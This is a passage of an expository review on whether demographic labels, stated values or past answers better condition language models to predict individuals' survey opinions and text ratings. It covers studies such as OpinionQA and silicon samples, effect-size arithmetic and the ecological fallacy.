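# Demographic labels versus explicit value statements as conditioning for language models

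## Describing a person to a language model: group membership, stated values and past answers

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. People often put a description of a person in the prompt. A pollster might describe a voter and ask how that voter would answer a questionnaire. A company might describe a customer so that its chatbot's replies suit her better. This is called conditioning, which means giving a model information about a person, in the prompt or as a training input, so that its output changes accordingly.

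A description of a person can list the groups she belongs to, state what she values, or show how she has answered questions in the past. Early researchers mostly used groups. They gave models the background characteristics of survey respondents and found that the models' pooled answers resembled those of real populations. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which traces this history, notes that the early tests checked only the pooled answers, not whether any one simulated person matched a real one. Researchers have since turned to simulating individuals, where the choice of description matters more because two people of the same age, sex and schooling can want opposite things.

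### One person, described five ways

Dolores, an invented example, is a retired school-bus driver. Someone who wants a model to take account of her could give it any of the following.

| Kind of content | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Demographic label | Woman, 67, white, high-school diploma, Catholic, lives in Ohio |
| Political identity | Republican; calls herself conservative |
| Value statement | "You look after the people near you, and you don't waste what you've been given." |
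| Stated wish about AI behaviour | "Short answer first. Tell me when you aren't sure. No sermons." |
| Past answers | Should the county run a free bus to the hospital? Yes. Should it raise the sales tax? No. |

A persona prompt, an instruction to answer as Dolores would, can contain any of these rows or all of them.

People can supply most of this information themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries, then had them talk to language models and rate the replies. Besides standard demographic questions, the survey asked participants to describe their "values, core beliefs, guiding principles in life" in their own words. Participants often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. A separate question asked how an AI should always behave, and participants wrote about factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness.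 The two questions collect different information, since a person's belief in hard work does not show whether they like long answers.

People's stated preferences are also a limited guide to what matters when they choose a model. Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities of a reply were to them, and afterwards they rated how much the same qualities had mattered in their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings, though they suspect that the particular conversations, the models or the task design may partly explain this.

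When nobody has asked a person about her values, a model can try to infer them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model then used the profile to predict that person's other ratings. The profile loses some of the detail in the raw ratings, but people can read it and object to it.

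Political identity is hard to classify. Researchers usually collect it along with age and sex, and Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, count Democrats among their 60 "demographic groups", as they do people over 65. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, list party and ideology separately from demographics, which they define as region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income.

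The second arrangement is better because people don't choose their age, whereas calling oneself a conservative reports a belief, often about the policies the survey covers. How a study classifies political identity can change its conclusion. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographic information generally added little to their predictions across five datasets. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where the demographic information included party affiliation. A reader who saw only the heading "demographics" would credit age and race with predictive power that probably came from politics.

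### Predicting a person, speaking as her, serving her

A profile of Dolores has at least three uses. It can help a language model predict for a researcher how she will vote on the hospital bus, play a character who talks like her in a simulated town meeting, or advise Dolores herself when she asks which phone plan to buy.

In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. Prediction is close to role-playing, since researchers often get their prediction by telling the model to answer as the person. But researchers can check a prediction against the answer Dolores actually gave, whereas readers can only judge whether a speech in her voice is plausible and fair to her. When the model is serving Dolores, it doesn't matter whether its answers resemble hers.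 If she tends to skip her blood-pressure pills, the accurate prediction is that she will skip them tomorrow, but skipping them would be poor advice.

Success at one use may not carry over to another. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a persona may produce plausible or personalized text and still fail to preserve the individual's actual answers. When users judge the replies, the value of a profile depends on the user. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, users it labels "expressive" preferred the replies written with a profile 62.8% of the time, while "light responders" preferred them 38.1% of the time. The profile also became less useful as the conversation went on, perhaps because the conversation revealed some of the same information about the user.

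### Individual-level and group-level accuracy

For prediction, researchers keep score in two ways. Individual-level accuracy is how well a model predicts what one particular person answered. Hwang and colleagues measure it by holding back some of a respondent's survey answers and counting how often the model picks the same option. Group-level accuracy is how well the model reproduces the average or the spread of answers in a group. For this, Santurkar and colleagues compare two distributions over the answer options and measure how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. With N options in order, the score is

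1 − distance / (N − 1).

Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in the group picks "a great deal". A model that always picks the next option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while a model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

A model can predict a group's distribution of answers well but its members' individual answers badly, because errors cancel. If five neighbours say yes and five say no, a model that gets all ten wrong still predicts a five-to-five split. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy while adding detail to the profiles, and found a milder example. The extra detail brought the predicted distribution closer to the truth, because the model gave an overused answer less often and an underused one more often, but it matched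 fewer individuals than before. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) likewise found that models reproduce a group's spread of answers far better than any one member's answer.

Part of the difficulty is that people with the same demographic labels can differ widely, and a better model would not solve this. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which used data from a US nutrition survey, gives the example of two white women aged 67, one of whom consumes 800 kilocalories in a day and the other 2,200. If the profile contains only demographic labels, the model receives the same text for both women and has no basis for predicting different answers. Researchers can correct the model's estimate for the whole population with a modest amount of human data, but the individual predictions stay poor.

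Hwang and colleagues illustrate the same thing with opinions. Two Asian women, both political independents, disagree about whether gun owners with children must keep every gun unloaded. One calls it essential, the other important but not essential. Given only the labels, the model assigns both women the second answer. Their earlier answers about guns and video games distinguish them.

### How much a label can explain

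A worked example puts numbers on this. Dolores's town has 600 adults, 300 over the age of 50 and 300 under it. Half of the 600 hold that looking after one's neighbours is a duty. The town is considering the free hospital bus, and support for it falls out like this:

| | Hold the value | Do not hold it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 160 of 200 support | 20 of 100 support | 180 of 300 (60%) |
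| Under 50 | 80 of 100 support | 40 of 200 support | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Whole town | 240 of 300 (80%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |

Without any information about a resident, a guess is right half the time. If we know only each resident's age group, the best policy is to guess "support" for everyone over 50 and "oppose" for everyone under 50, which is right for 360 of 600 people, or 60%. If we know only the value instead, the best policy is right for 480 people, or 80%.

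Researchers often report the share of variance explained, which measures how much of the disagreement among people a fact about them accounts for. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the town's average is 0.5, every resident is 0.5 away from it, and the variance (the average squared distance) is 0.25. The two age groups average 0.6 and 0.4. Each is 0.1 from the town's average, which gives a squared distance of 0.01, so age explains 0.01/0.25, or 4% of the variance. For the value, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a squared distance of 0.09 and a share of 36%.

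The 4% of variance that age explains seems small partly because it is a squared correlation. The value explains nine times as much variance as age but adds only three times as many correct guesses (180 against 60). Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, criticized the same misreading in medicine and psychology, where a treatment that accounts for "only 10% of the variance" can correspond to raising the success rate from 34% to 66%. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, give the two rates as 0.50 + r/2 and 0.50 − r/2, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.20 gives the 60/40 split in the town, and 0.60 gives the 80/20 split.

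The formula assumes that both the groups and the outcomes divide evenly, and Randolph and Edmondson report criticism of that assumption. Real opinions are often lopsided. If 90% of the older residents and 70% of the younger ones supported the bus, age would explain about 6% of the variance, more than before. But the best guess would be "support" for everybody, so knowing someone's age would not add any correct guesses. Since variance explained and improvement in correct guesses can differ in this way, it is worth checking which one a study reports.

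In this town, age matters only because more of the older residents hold the value. Among people who hold it, 80% of each age group support the bus. Real populations rarely fit this pattern exactly, and a label can carry information that a value statement leaves out.

### Why the best guess is the group's typical answer

Suppose 60% of residents over 50 answer "support" and 40% answer "oppose", and a model must guess a resident's answer from this age label alone. Always guessing "support" is right 60% of the time. The model could instead reproduce the group's split by guessing "support" for a random 60% of residents and "oppose" for the rest, but it would then be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). When the score counts exact matches, the best single guess from a label is always the group's most common answer.

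If those best guesses are pooled as if they were survey answers, everyone over 50 supports the bus and everyone under 50 opposes it. The model has each group's majority right and has the best individual score that the label allows. But the pooled answers widen the gap between the age groups from 20 percentage points to 100 and leave out the views of the 120 older residents who oppose the bus. When the model writes free-text speeches instead of ticking boxes, a similar flattening can appear as caricature.

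When predictions on a numerical scale are scored by squared error, the best single guess for all members of a group is the group's average. If half of the group answers 1 and the other half answers 5, that guess is 3. A model that predicts 3 for every member matches the group's average exactly, even though no member answered 3.

Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups, with more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, for instance. *Mind the Gaps* describes "digital twins", simulated people built from rich records of real individuals. The twins reached 87.7% of the best accuracy that could be expected of a human, but their answers varied much less than those of the people they copied. On new material, their answers correlated only weakly (about 0.20) with those of the real individuals and moved closer to the population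 average.

Predictions can score high on accuracy even when they ignore group differences entirely. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared 164 combinations of model and prompting method with a baseline that ignores demographics and predicts the survey's overall centre for every group. The baseline was at least as accurate in 157 of the comparisons. The combinations had a median score of 0.832 for accuracy and 0.060 for recovering the differences between groups.

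Models are less accurate about people who differ from their group's typical member. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could infer users' preferences from hints in long conversation histories. Accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that contradicted it.

The typical answer is the right response to a request for one best guess, but it becomes a problem when someone treats a collection of these guesses as a population. Asking the model for the group's whole distribution of answers helps. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models describe a group's distribution better than they simulate it. But even an accurate estimate that 60% of a group supports a policy doesn't show what a particular member thinks.

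### The ecological fallacy

Social scientists met a version of this problem long before language models. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), W. S. Robinson used 1930 data from the nine US census divisions to compare the percentage of residents who were Black with the percentage who were illiterate. The correlation was 0.946 across divisions but only 0.203 across individuals. For foreign birth and illiteracy, the correlation changed sign. Across individuals it was 0.118, with about 10% of the foreign-born illiterate compared with 3% of the native-born. Across divisions it was −0.619, meaning that divisions with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have lower illiteracy.

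Percentages for an area do not determine which people in it have which trait. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate residents of all races. Those totals could be the same whether all of these Black residents were illiterate or none were. In fact, about 4,000 were. Robinson concluded that researchers cannot use correlations between areas in place of correlations between persons.

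Inferring facts about individuals from facts about their groups is now known as the ecological fallacy. Language model researchers use the term a little more loosely than Robinson's argument implies, to mean treating a group's average tendency as true of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) gives an example from rating offensive text. White raters may on average be more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that does not mean any given white rater will.

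### Where the data on values and opinions come from

To compare labels with values, researchers need real people who have reported both, along with their opinions. Much of the work on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats values as the goals people need to meet universal requirements of life, such as biological survival and cooperation with others. The original theory has ten values, including security, tradition, benevolence, achievement and self-direction, and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. A later version divides the same circle into 19 values.

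In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read a description of someone in a sentence or two ("It is important to her to have a good time") and rate how much they are like that person, instead of rating abstract words. A researcher can therefore turn the answers into value statements with little rewriting.

Since 1981, the World Values Survey's network of social scientists has carried out representative national surveys of values and beliefs in almost 100 countries.

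According to FORS's *European Social Survey in a nutshell*, the European Social Survey has run every two years since 2002 in about 30 countries, with a random sample of at least 1,500 people in each. It asks about demographics, opinions and Schwartz's values together. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* that the survey used a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire through its eleventh round and switched to 20 shorter, gender-neutral items in the twelfth (2025–26), so scores from before and after the switch are not directly comparable.

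The General Social Survey began in 1972, according to NORC's *The General Social Survey*. NORC, based at the University of Chicago, used to interview a representative sample of Americans every year and now does so every two years.

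## Predicting Americans' answers to opinion polls

Opinion polls make a convenient test because a researcher can describe a respondent to a model, ask it a poll question, and compare its answer with the respondent's recorded answer. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) did this in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters.

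### Backstories and votes

Argyle and colleagues turned each ANES participant's survey answers into a short first-person backstory. The backstory could have ten elements: race, gender, age, state, church attendance, party, position on a liberal–conservative scale, interest in politics, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, and how the American flag made them feel. Only the first four are demographic labels in the narrow sense. The researchers then had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probability it gave each candidate's name. They called the simulated respondents a "silicon sample".

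The averages came out close to the survey's. GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39% in 2012, against 40% among the human respondents. It gave Donald Trump 43% in 2016 (against 48%) and 47% in 2020 (against 41%). To compare simulated and real voters one by one, the researchers counted any probability above 0.5 as a vote for the Republican. The votes then matched this often:

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
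|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Strong partisans are easy to predict, since most of them vote for their own party. The backstories of pure independents still included race, age, gender, church attendance and ideology, but GPT-3 predicted their 2020 votes barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, was 0.02 for this group and 0.77 for the whole sample. Argyle and colleagues point out that pure independents are hard for anyone to predict, because they are the most torn between the parties and the least interested in politics.

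Despite these one-by-one matches, Argyle and colleagues claim only that GPT-3 can reproduce groups. In another study, they gave GPT-3 eleven of a participant's answers and had it supply the twelfth. GPT-3's output is partly random, so the same backstory can produce different answers on different runs. The researchers therefore expected the answers to resemble the human data as a whole, and did not check whether each one matched its own participant's. They compared how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, such as church attendance and vote. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of these relationships differed from the human data by an average of only −0.026. A silicon sample like this could help a researcher find out which attitudes and backgrounds go together in a population, even if many of the simulated answers didn't match those of the people they were based on.

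### OpinionQA and single group labels

Santurkar and colleagues studied opinions in general rather than votes. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 polls from Pew Research's American Trends Panel, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, health and personal relationships. Thousands of Americans answered each poll. For every question, the researchers calculated the distribution of answers in the whole population and in each of their 60 groups. Much of the later work uses OpinionQA.

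To get a comparable distribution from a model, they showed it the question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next word. Without any description of a person, all nine models they tested were further from the US public as a whole than the least typical of the 60 groups was.

They then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups, such as Republicans, Asian Americans and Jews, on 500 contentious questions. They stated the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical reply, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers. This scoring is generous, because someone using a model to predict unknown answers could not tell which version to keep.

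Even so, the improvement was modest. Every model except the small model ada gave answers closer to those of the groups, but most improved by about the same amount for every group, so a model that had matched some groups better than others still did. Each prompt also contained only one label, so the test did not show whether a fuller description would help, or whether a model could predict one person's answers as well as a group's.

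### Labels against past answers

Hwang and colleagues studied both questions. They sampled 100 respondents for each of 15 OpinionQA topics and set aside 20% of each person's answers, up to 16, to build a profile. They then prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to predict the remaining answers. Some prompts listed the person's demographics, some gave party and ideology (which the researchers together call "ideology"), and some gave past answers rewritten as statements, such as "I attend gun shows sometimes." Some prompts included all the past answers set aside, and others only the three or eight closest in meaning to the new question.

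| What the prompt contained | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% |
| Demographics, party and ideology | 47% |
| 3 closest past answers | 51% |
| 8 closest past answers | 52% |
| Party, ideology and 8 closest past answers | 53% |
| Demographics and 8 closest past answers | 53% |
| Demographics, party, ideology and all past answers | 51% |
| Demographics, party, ideology and 8 closest past answers | 54% |

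The margin of error is about one percentage point. Compared with giving the model no description, supplying all the labels raised the score by four points, and supplying eight past answers raised it by nine. Adding the labels to the past answers raised it by about two more. Most questions had three or four options. When the researchers merged neighbouring options, so that "very likely" and "somewhat likely" counted as the same answer, the score was 62% with no description, 65% with the labels and 70% with everything.

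Past answers clearly beat labels here, but they had an advantage because they came from the same poll as the questions the model had to predict. The model was predicting views on gun-safety courses from views on gun shows. Dolores's opinion of gun shows would probably be much less useful for predicting her opinion of the hospital bus. The experiment shows that a few answers on a subject predict other answers on that subject, but not that past answers reveal a person's general outlook.

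Past answers could also mislead the model. One respondent, a Black Democrat, had said that the phrase "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. The model had to predict whether "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" did. Given the labels alone, it correctly predicted yes. Given the past answer, which used the same wording as one of the options, it predicted no.

Hwang and colleagues had reason to expect demographics to help little in predicting answers. When they compared pairs of respondents who shared demographics, kappa for their answers clustered around 0.5, which is well above chance but far from full agreement.

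A similar argument about political identity is weaker than it looks. Among pairs who gave the same answer to at least 70% of their shared questions, around 80% had different ideologies. But about 84% of all pairs in the data had different ideologies, so we would expect about the same percentage among like-minded pairs if ideology had nothing to do with opinions.

Political identity is informative about some topics and nearly useless for others, a difference the overall figure of 80% does not show. On political views, 40% of like-minded pairs shared an ideology, well over twice the rate among all pairs. On automation, 18% did, hardly more than chance would produce.

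### Choosing what goes into the prompt

In Hwang's table, the eight closest past answers worked better than the full set (54% against 51%), so extra information can apparently make predictions worse. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection* (2023), Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues tested this on 197 of the questions about guns. Two students and ChatGPT first judged which of a respondent's 12 labels were relevant to each question (citizenship, for example, might not be). Adding one irrelevant label changed about 30% of ChatGPT's predictions and 40% of those from Meta's open model Llama 3.1.

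Accuracy fell by only about two points in each case, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out. But the prediction for a particular person, such as Dolores, may still depend on whether somebody included her marital status.

Do and colleagues tried to fix this with a procedure called Chain-of-Opinion. The model first discards the labels it classifies as irrelevant. It then ranks the person's past answers by how useful they seem for the new question and keeps the best. Next, it reasons towards a prediction in steps borrowed from a theory of environmental behaviour, in which values shape beliefs, beliefs shape norms, and norms shape what people do. Finally, it repeats the prediction with 8, 10 and 12 past answers and takes the most common result.

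On 5,603 questions from OpinionQA, ChatGPT matched 50.2% of answers with the fullest version of Hwang's prompt and 52.7% with the whole procedure. Of the steps tested alone, reasoning from values added the most, at 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for ranking the answers and 0.4 for discarding labels. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved much more, from 44.2% to 54.4%. But an ordinary instruction to think step by step alone raised it to 52.3%, so most of its improvement probably came from reasoning of any kind.

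The model in this experiment inferred people's values from their demographics and political identity, and their beliefs and norms from their past answers. Nobody told the model what they valued, so the result is not quite evidence for value statements. Inferring values from labels is open to the same objection as using the labels themselves, since two people with identical labels will get identical values.

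Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, used two American and two German surveys and six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 20 questions per survey, they made a new profile by picking five facts about the respondents from the survey's other questions. They tried several ways of picking these facts, including statistical methods and asking the model itself.

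Profiles made of the five items that correlated most strongly with the target question in the human data matched the real distribution of answers most closely. Profiles made of items the models chose themselves did worse, and those choices were unstable. Even the largest Llama model's most frequent choice appeared in only 58% of runs. Models apparently cannot be relied on to pick the facts about a person that will improve their predictions.

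The profiles also worked better on questions that divide people than on questions where nearly everyone agrees. This makes sense if a model's default answer is usually the majority's, as Fröhling and colleagues suggest. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the default would already be right, and a profile could only move the model away from it.

This study is of limited use to pollsters because finding the items that correlate with a question requires human answers to that question or a very similar one, which pollsters hoped to avoid collecting. The researchers also scored only the pooled answers, so the study doesn't show whether the chosen profiles also predicted individuals better.

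They also did not analyse which items each method selected. In the American part of the World Values Survey, 203 of the 337 available items were attitudes and only 28 were socio-demographic. Most of the items available to the correlation method were therefore other opinions, so its success may partly repeat Hwang's finding about past answers.

### Is it demographics or political identity?

The demographic descriptions that researchers report as effective often include politics, as Argyle's backstories did. Hwang's table has no row for demographics alone, and the prompt the paper labels "demographic-only" lists the person's party and ideology. Those two details could in principle account for all four points that the labels added.

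Studies using the 2024 ANES differ on whether to tell the model about respondents' politics. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) includes party and ideology among its 11 facts about each respondent. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) uses 10 facts, including income, number of children and the race of the respondent's spouse, but leaves politics out. Their results are therefore not directly comparable as findings about demographics.

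There is good evidence that political identity contributes most of the accuracy in predicting votes. Argyle and colleagues removed elements from their 2016 backstories and found that GPT-3 could predict votes from either party or ideology, and more accurately from party. With both removed, it still predicted votes better from the eight remaining elements together than from any single element. The researchers call these eight elements demographic, although they include interest in politics and feelings about the flag.

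*Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) examined the same question with a conventional statistical model of vote choice. It shuffled one fact at a time among the respondents, so that each person had somebody else's value, and measured how much accuracy fell. Shuffling party reduced accuracy by about 0.31, and shuffling age, the next most important fact, reduced it by about a quarter as much. This method can understate the importance of demographics, because a label such as race may help to determine which party a person identifies with, and the method then attributes that effect to party. Even so, party is by far the most useful single fact to include in a profile for predicting a vote.

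For opinions, Hwang's results by topic give an indirect answer.

| Topic | No description | Demographics, party and ideology | The same plus 8 past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | 41% | 51% | 52% |
| Guns | 40% | 51% | 63% |
| Automation | 44% | 49% | 48% |
| Views on gender | 43% | 44% | 57% |
| Gender and leadership | 50% | 45% | 59% |

The labels helped most on political views and guns, where the parties disagree sharply. On political views, adding past answers to the labels barely improved the predictions. On the two gender topics, the labels had no effect or made predictions worse, although the prompt included each respondent's sex. If demographics explained the gains on other topics, one would expect them to help on these too. The pattern also fits the exception Sorensen and colleagues found in their experiments with value profiles, since their survey of political opinions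 was OpinionQA.

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested profiles that contained no political information. They gave two models up to eight facts about American respondents to the World Values Survey: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Across 31 questions and more than 70,000 predictions, adding the profiles to the prompts did not clearly improve overall agreement with human answers, and often made it significantly worse. Agreement barely changed on most questions. It worsened mainly on a few questions and for groups with few members in the survey. Both models were small (Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B), and a stronger model might make better use of the same facts.

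Fröhling and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests the same conclusion. Giorgi and colleagues (2024) had models rate and write text in the role of described people, and found that political ideology influenced the results most and gender least.

I would not conclude that demographics are worthless.

 

In Hwang's main table, adding demographics to the eight closest past answers helped by one point, and so did adding party and ideology. But the objection is largely right about votes and partisan questions, where a profile without political identity leaves out the most useful label. On the gender topics, the labels failed even though they included party and ideology.

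### Newer models

Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, text-davinci-003 and the early ChatGPT, but demographic labels have not become more informative. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to estimate how groups of Americans had answered several surveys. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the estimate to match the real distribution.

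On one of the Pew polls in OpinionQA, the error was 17.1% when the prompt did not describe anyone. Adding only that the person was from the USA reduced it to 13.9%, and adding a group label instead, such as the person's sex or age bracket, reduced it to 13.0%. On another Pew poll, the error was slightly higher with a group label (17.8%) than with the country alone (17.3%). Much of the gain from a group label may therefore reflect how Americans answer in general rather than how that group answers. However, these figures average over many kinds of label, and the benefit from party labels could be larger.

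Lee and colleagues also had the model write personas from people's behaviour elsewhere, including film reviews and shopping histories. These rarely beat the single label. Personas written from respondents' earlier answers to the same survey did better, and improved with more answers. The gains were especially large for small groups. This agrees with Hwang and colleagues' findings from three years earlier, although Lee and colleagues scored groups rather than individuals.

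Newer models still give much the same answers for people with the same labels. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared people of the same sex, age group, education and region on questions about environmental policy. Two human respondents who matched on all four chose the same pair of answers between 3.7% and 7.6% of the time. Two personas played by GPT-6-sol did so 46 to 47% of the time, which is less than the older GPT-4.1-mini's 51 to 93% but still several times the human rate. When the profile includes politics, party explains too much of the variation in the models' answers, 2.5 to 7.6 times as much as in people's, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*.

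Richer profiles can improve predictions, but not reliably. Fröhling and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues (2026), who predicted people's survey answers best from long interviews with them, and nearly as well from structured survey data. Accuracy dropped significantly when the profile contained only age, gender, race and political ideology. The polling firm Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, reported more mixed results in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* It added voter records and attitudes to its simulated respondents' profiles and switched to a newer model. Its predictions of 2026 midterm votes improved the most with the fullest profiles, but its predictions of Trump's approval rating got worse with those same profiles. Its predictions about immigration were very inaccurate whatever the profile contained.

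## Whether training on demographic data helps: ratings of offensive text and group surveys

In most of the polling experiments, researchers put demographic labels in a prompt and relied on what the model had already learned about people with those labels. When the labels barely help, the model may be misjudging how such people answer, or people who share the labels may answer differently from one another. Training helps to separate these explanations. If a model trains on thousands of real answers, each paired with the labels of the person who gave it, and the labels still don't improve its predictions, they probably provide little information about how a person will answer.

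Much of this research uses datasets in which several people rate the same tweet, comment or email for how toxic, offensive or polite it is. The raters often disagree, and some datasets also record each rater's age, sex, race and education.

### Prompting a model to rate text as someone else

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested 17 models on seven datasets about toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance (whether a writer favours or opposes something). The profiles in their prompts included political identity. One prompt, for example, asked how a white woman aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree and liberal politics, would rate the toxicity of a text.

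In the most extreme case, adding profiles changed more than 80% of a small model's predictions. But no change was consistent across all the models, and the models that changed most did not improve most. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the profile the same also changed up to 35% of the predictions for OPT-IML, one of the two best models.

For two datasets, Beck and colleagues had the raters' real profiles and could compare each prediction with that person's own rating.

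| Model | Toxicity, no profile | Toxicity, with profile | Sentiment, no profile | Sentiment, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 43% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| OPT-IML | 42% | 45% | 28% | 32% |

The profiles added between one and four points, and both models still got more than half of the ratings wrong. For the other five datasets, the researchers reused the toxicity raters' profiles, so those results can't show whether a profile helps predict the person it describes.

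### How much a rater's background explains

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much there was to predict. They took ten datasets of rated text and fitted a regression to each, with no language model involved:

rating = effects of the rater's characteristics + baseline for the text + remainder.

Each text gets its own baseline in the regression, so a difference between a vile comment and a mild one is not counted as a difference between people. Hu and Collier then calculated what share of the total variance came from the raters' characteristics and what share from the text. For comparison, they ran a similar regression on votes in the 2012 US presidential election.

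| What people rated | Facts about the raters | Explained by those facts | Explained by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Twitter, Reddit and 4chan) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24.3% |
| Social acceptability (Reddit) | Demographics | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 19.8% |
| Toxicity (tweets) | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Sentiment | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 29.3% |
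| Social bias | Demographics | 3.1% | 72.7% |
| Offensiveness | Demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% |
| Toxicity (volunteers, 87 countries) | Demographics | 1.7% | 41.5% |
| Politeness | Demographics | 1.4% | 44.0% |
| Social acceptability (volunteers, 87 countries) | Demographics | 0.5% | 50.8% |
| *Vote for president, 2012* | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | |

The facts about the raters explain less than 10% of the variance in nine of the ten datasets. In the tenth, those facts include attitudes and behaviour. These percentages slightly understate how much the labels explain, because the total variance includes differences between texts, which no fact about a rater could explain. Of the variance that the text does not explain, the rater facts explain a larger share, about 4% for offensiveness and just under 15% at most.

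Ratings of offensiveness are also lopsided. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that 58% of the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, the dataset behind the offensiveness and politeness rows, are "not offensive at all", so a demographic label that shifts the probabilities slightly will rarely change which rating is most likely.

The regression adds up a separate effect for each fact, so it would miss an effect of age that existed only among women. Hu and Collier call it a weak baseline for that reason. They suggest that part of the unexplained variance may come from personality and moral and political beliefs, which these datasets seldom record.

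They also gave six models the profiles and found modest, uneven gains. GPT-4, the most accurate of the six, did slightly worse with profiles on three of the four datasets and better on the fourth, which covered irony. On one toxicity dataset, the variance explained by Llama-2-70b's predictions rose from 17% to 40%. The raters' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, so most of the improvement can't have come from information about the raters. The longer prompt may have helped a weak model with the task.

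Hu and Collier went back to the election survey, where some answers are easy to predict from a respondent's profile and others are hard. They paired each of 21 questions with two sets of facts. The best model captured 81% of the variance that the regression could explain, even though the regression was trained on the answers and the model was not. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none of it. Prompting therefore works fairly well when the profile is informative, which it isn't for most rating tasks.

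### Prompting for a group's ratings

Labels might still help a model predict how a group rates a text on average. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested nine models on POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings. Without a label, the models' ratings were closer to white raters' than to Black or Asian raters'. The researchers then named a group in the question, as in "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?"

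Sun and colleagues report inconsistent results from naming the rater's group in the prompt. Doing so improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black raters found a comment but made no difference to GPT-4's. It worsened both models' predictions of Black raters' politeness ratings. Some models often refused to answer when the prompt named a group, which may have affected the results.

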